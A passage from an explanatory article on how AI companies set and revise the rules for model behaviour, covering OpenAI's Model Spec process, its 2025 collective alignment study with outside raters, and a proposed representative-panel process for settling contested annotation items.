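The people who revise the rules are usually employees. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes and that a group from several departments approves them. The company writes that models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". This could mean that no correct answer exists, or that one exists but people won't agree on it.

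For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also had about 1,000 outsiders in 19 countries each review 5 to 20 prompts whose ideal answer might be subjective. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

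The researchers turned these gaps into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model proposed new wording and tested whether the new wording brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

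In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence about the public's views but had no authority, because the company could overrule them. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the project's limitations. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

The project also focused on preferences that participants shared. It sent disagreements between the public and the Model Spec to rule-writers, but left disagreements among participants, which are the contested items in the strict sense, for future research. The company acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone on these items. A follow-up, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues' *CoVal* (2026), pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria for judging the answers, so that developers can examine why people preferred one answer to another.

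Participants in the 2025 project worked alone and did not have to weigh one principle against another. Deliberation would let them hear objections before they vote. The encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems concludes that discussion usually improves people's judgment, although it can also spread misleading evidence or give a bad leader too much influence. Discussion also makes opinions less independent, which is a problem if the votes are evidence but matters less if the participants have authority to decide.

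Another approach, called Collective Constitutional AI, has a representative outside group choose the principles, which a language model then applies. A developer could use a similar process for contested items:

1. Collect several labels for each item, and ask some annotators again later to identify slips.
2. Group similar contested items and choose a few clear examples.
3. Give a representative panel the examples, the relevant facts and the annotators' reasons, and have it agree on a rule or vote.
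4. Have annotators apply the rule to the remaining items, and return any that it doesn't settle to the panel.

One decision could then replace hundreds of labels on the same kind of comment. If those labels came from an unrepresentative pool, they would only have entrenched the views of that pool's majority. The panel's make-up would matter a great deal, as it did for the committee of five. Annotators who follow the new rule will also agree nearly unanimously, even if 45 percent of people object to the rule, so the developer would have to keep the original opinions to know that it is contested.
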